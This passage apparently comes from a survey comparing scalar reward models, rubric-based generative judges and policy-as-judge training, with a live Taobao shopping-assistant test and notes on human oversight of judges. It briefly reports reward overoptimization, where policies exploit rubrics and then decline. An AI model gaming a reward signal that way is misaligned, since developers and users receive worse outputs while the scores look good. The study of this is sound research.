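Even after refinement, the rubrics made many errors when comparing strong responses. Their agreement with GPT-4.1 on these pairs rose from 40.3% to between 48% and 49%, with ties counted as wrong. In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, and refined rubrics delayed the decline. Zhang and colleagues report no such runs for scalar reward models, so their results don't establish that rubrics resist overoptimization better.

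### A 14-day test on Taobao

Nearly all these results depend on benchmarks or on other language models. *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides rare evidence from users. It describes a generative judge that Alibaba built for the shopping assistant on Taobao, its online marketplace. The judge's labels come largely from shoppers' behavior. The researchers traced each shopper's activity back from a purchase, rewrote it as a conversation with an assistant, and labeled the response that fit the shopper's later behavior as better. GPT-5.6 wrote example evaluations with weighted criteria. The judge first learned to imitate these and was then trained with GRPO.

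In a 14-day test with live users, reported in November 2026, the assistant trained with this judge gave effective help 1.39 percentage points more often than the control (p = 0.043), and its satisfaction rate was 2.33 points higher (p = 0.008). Its slowest responses were also about 18% faster, which may explain some of the increase in satisfaction.

This is good evidence that training with a generative judge can help real people, but the online test didn't compare it with a scalar reward model. Sun and colleagues don't describe how they trained the control. In an offline test scored by another model, the assistant scored 0.653 before training, 0.728 after training with this judge as the reward, and 0.715 after training with a Gemini model that experts had calibrated.

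They did compare judges on 373 shopping decisions labeled by experts. Their 27-billion-parameter judge was right 82.6% of the time, or 87.4% when it could look up product information. A scalar model trained from the same base on the same preference pairs scored 66.2%. But the generative judge had also learned from GPT-5.6's evaluations and fact checks, so the 16-point gap isn't due to its output format alone. The scoring also makes existing judges hard to compare. A pairwise judge had to choose correctly in both orders, which random guessing achieves a quarter of the time, while a scalar model's choice doesn't depend on the order. That may be one reason why Skywork-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.9% and the existing generative reward models scored at most 50.7%.

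### The case for scalar reward models

The most obvious advantage of a scalar model is speed, because it processes a response once without generating any text. A generative judge with outputs as long as those of Su and colleagues' final judge would generate about 70,000 tokens per prompt to score 16 rollouts one at a time.

Benchmark accuracy isn't a clear reason to give up the speed of scalar models. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the scalar Skywork-V2 based on Qwen3-8B averaged 83.2, ahead of DeepSeek-GRM-27B (76.7) and the 70-billion-parameter J1 (78.7). Their own slow judge, built on the same base model, averaged 84.2. It led on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content, but trailed on the other two benchmarks. The pattern is similar in *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), where an older Skywork model scored 76.5, above four generative judges (65.2 to 70.1) but below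 the paper's own generative judge (79.4).

Data explains much of the difference. Skywork-V2 learned from about 20 million comparisons curated by people and AI together, while Wu and colleagues' judge learned from 20,000. Model size also matters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar models outperform generative judges at 7 or 8 billion parameters but gain little from growing to 70 billion, whereas generative judges improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

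A scalar model also gives fine-grained scores, so two responses almost never tie, but the differences can be arbitrary. When Viswanathan and colleagues asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", the Skywork reward model scored two acceptable sentences 33.1 and 8.0. Their checklist judge scored the same sentences 97.3 and 96.6. If these were the only two rollouts in a group, GRPO would give them the same advantages under either scorer, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

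The best argument for scalar models may be that people can recognize quality they can't describe. A reader can prefer one ending to another without being able to write a criterion that separates them, and a model trained on many such choices can learn the pattern. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives indirect support. With the same generative judge throughout, rubric scores alone reached 77.0 on a newer version of RewardBench, a single overall score reached 80.0, and the two together reached 84.7. Each kind of score evidently captured something the other missed.

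Several hybrids are designed to keep the advantages of both. Wu and colleagues' network answers in fast mode and reasons only when that answer is uncertain, meaning that its probabilities for the two answers are close and too much probability goes to irrelevant tokens. This kept the average at 84.3 and used 22.5% fewer tokens than always reasoning, with savings of 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on the harder JudgeBench. For image generation, *Z-Reward* (2026) trains a fast scorer to reproduce the score distributions of a judge that reasons. *RRC* (2026) keeps the generative judge but builds rewards from rankings against a set of anchor responses. Its results improved with more anchors and more judging compute.

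### Human judgment and oversight

| | Scalar reward model | Separate judge with rubrics | Policy as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Thousands to millions of comparisons, unless AI supplies them | Often none; experts can write or check rubrics | Few or none |
| Compute per reward | One pass, no generated text | One token to thousands, sometimes for each criterion | The same, with a judge as large as the policy |
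| Unfamiliar responses | Weak with little data, much better with millions of pairs | Depends on the judge's ability and the criteria | The judge shares the policy's blind spots |
| Overoptimization | Well documented | Also documented; better judges and rubrics delay it | Documented for frozen copies; little evidence for joint training |
| Correcting an error | New comparisons and retraining | A change to the criterion or the judge | A change to the criterion; retraining the judge also changes the policy |

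All of these methods still depend on human judgment. In RLHF, people make the comparisons. In RLCF, they write the general requirement and the instructions for the 72B judge, which had learned from human data. In *Chasing the Tail*, GPT-4.1 does most of the judging, but the HealthBench criteria used for testing reflect experts' standards. Taobao's shoppers provided labels through their purchases, though a purchase doesn't prove that the buyer was happy with it. Annotators also reviewed 500 of the resulting training examples and accepted 94.2%. DeepSeek says that V4 needed only a small set of human annotations. With fewer labels, each choice about what to label and how to word a criterion affects more of the training.

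Rubrics make those choices easier to inspect. If a medical policy recommends the full bicarbonate dose, a doctor can read the rubric, see that a warning is missing and add it the same day. With a scalar model, the doctor could only confirm that the score was too high, and someone would have to collect comparisons and retrain the model. But an edited criterion may not have exactly the intended effect because, as Shan and Shao point out, a rubric works as a prompt, and its wording and format can change the scores.

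Some kinds of oversight require a separate reward model. A team can test a frozen reward model before training, let outsiders attack it, and run it again months later to learn why a policy changed. Its errors also come from partly different sources than the policy's, so a disagreement between the two can reveal a problem. When the policy is the judge, every update to the policy also changes the judge, so a test of the judge at step 100 is weak evidence about the judge at step 200.

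Developers could detect drift in the judge with little extra work by saving copies of it during training and having each copy score the same set of human-labeled responses. This would miss any factual error that the policy and judge share and the labeled set doesn't cover, so a team would still need a separate judge or a person to examine some of the new responses.
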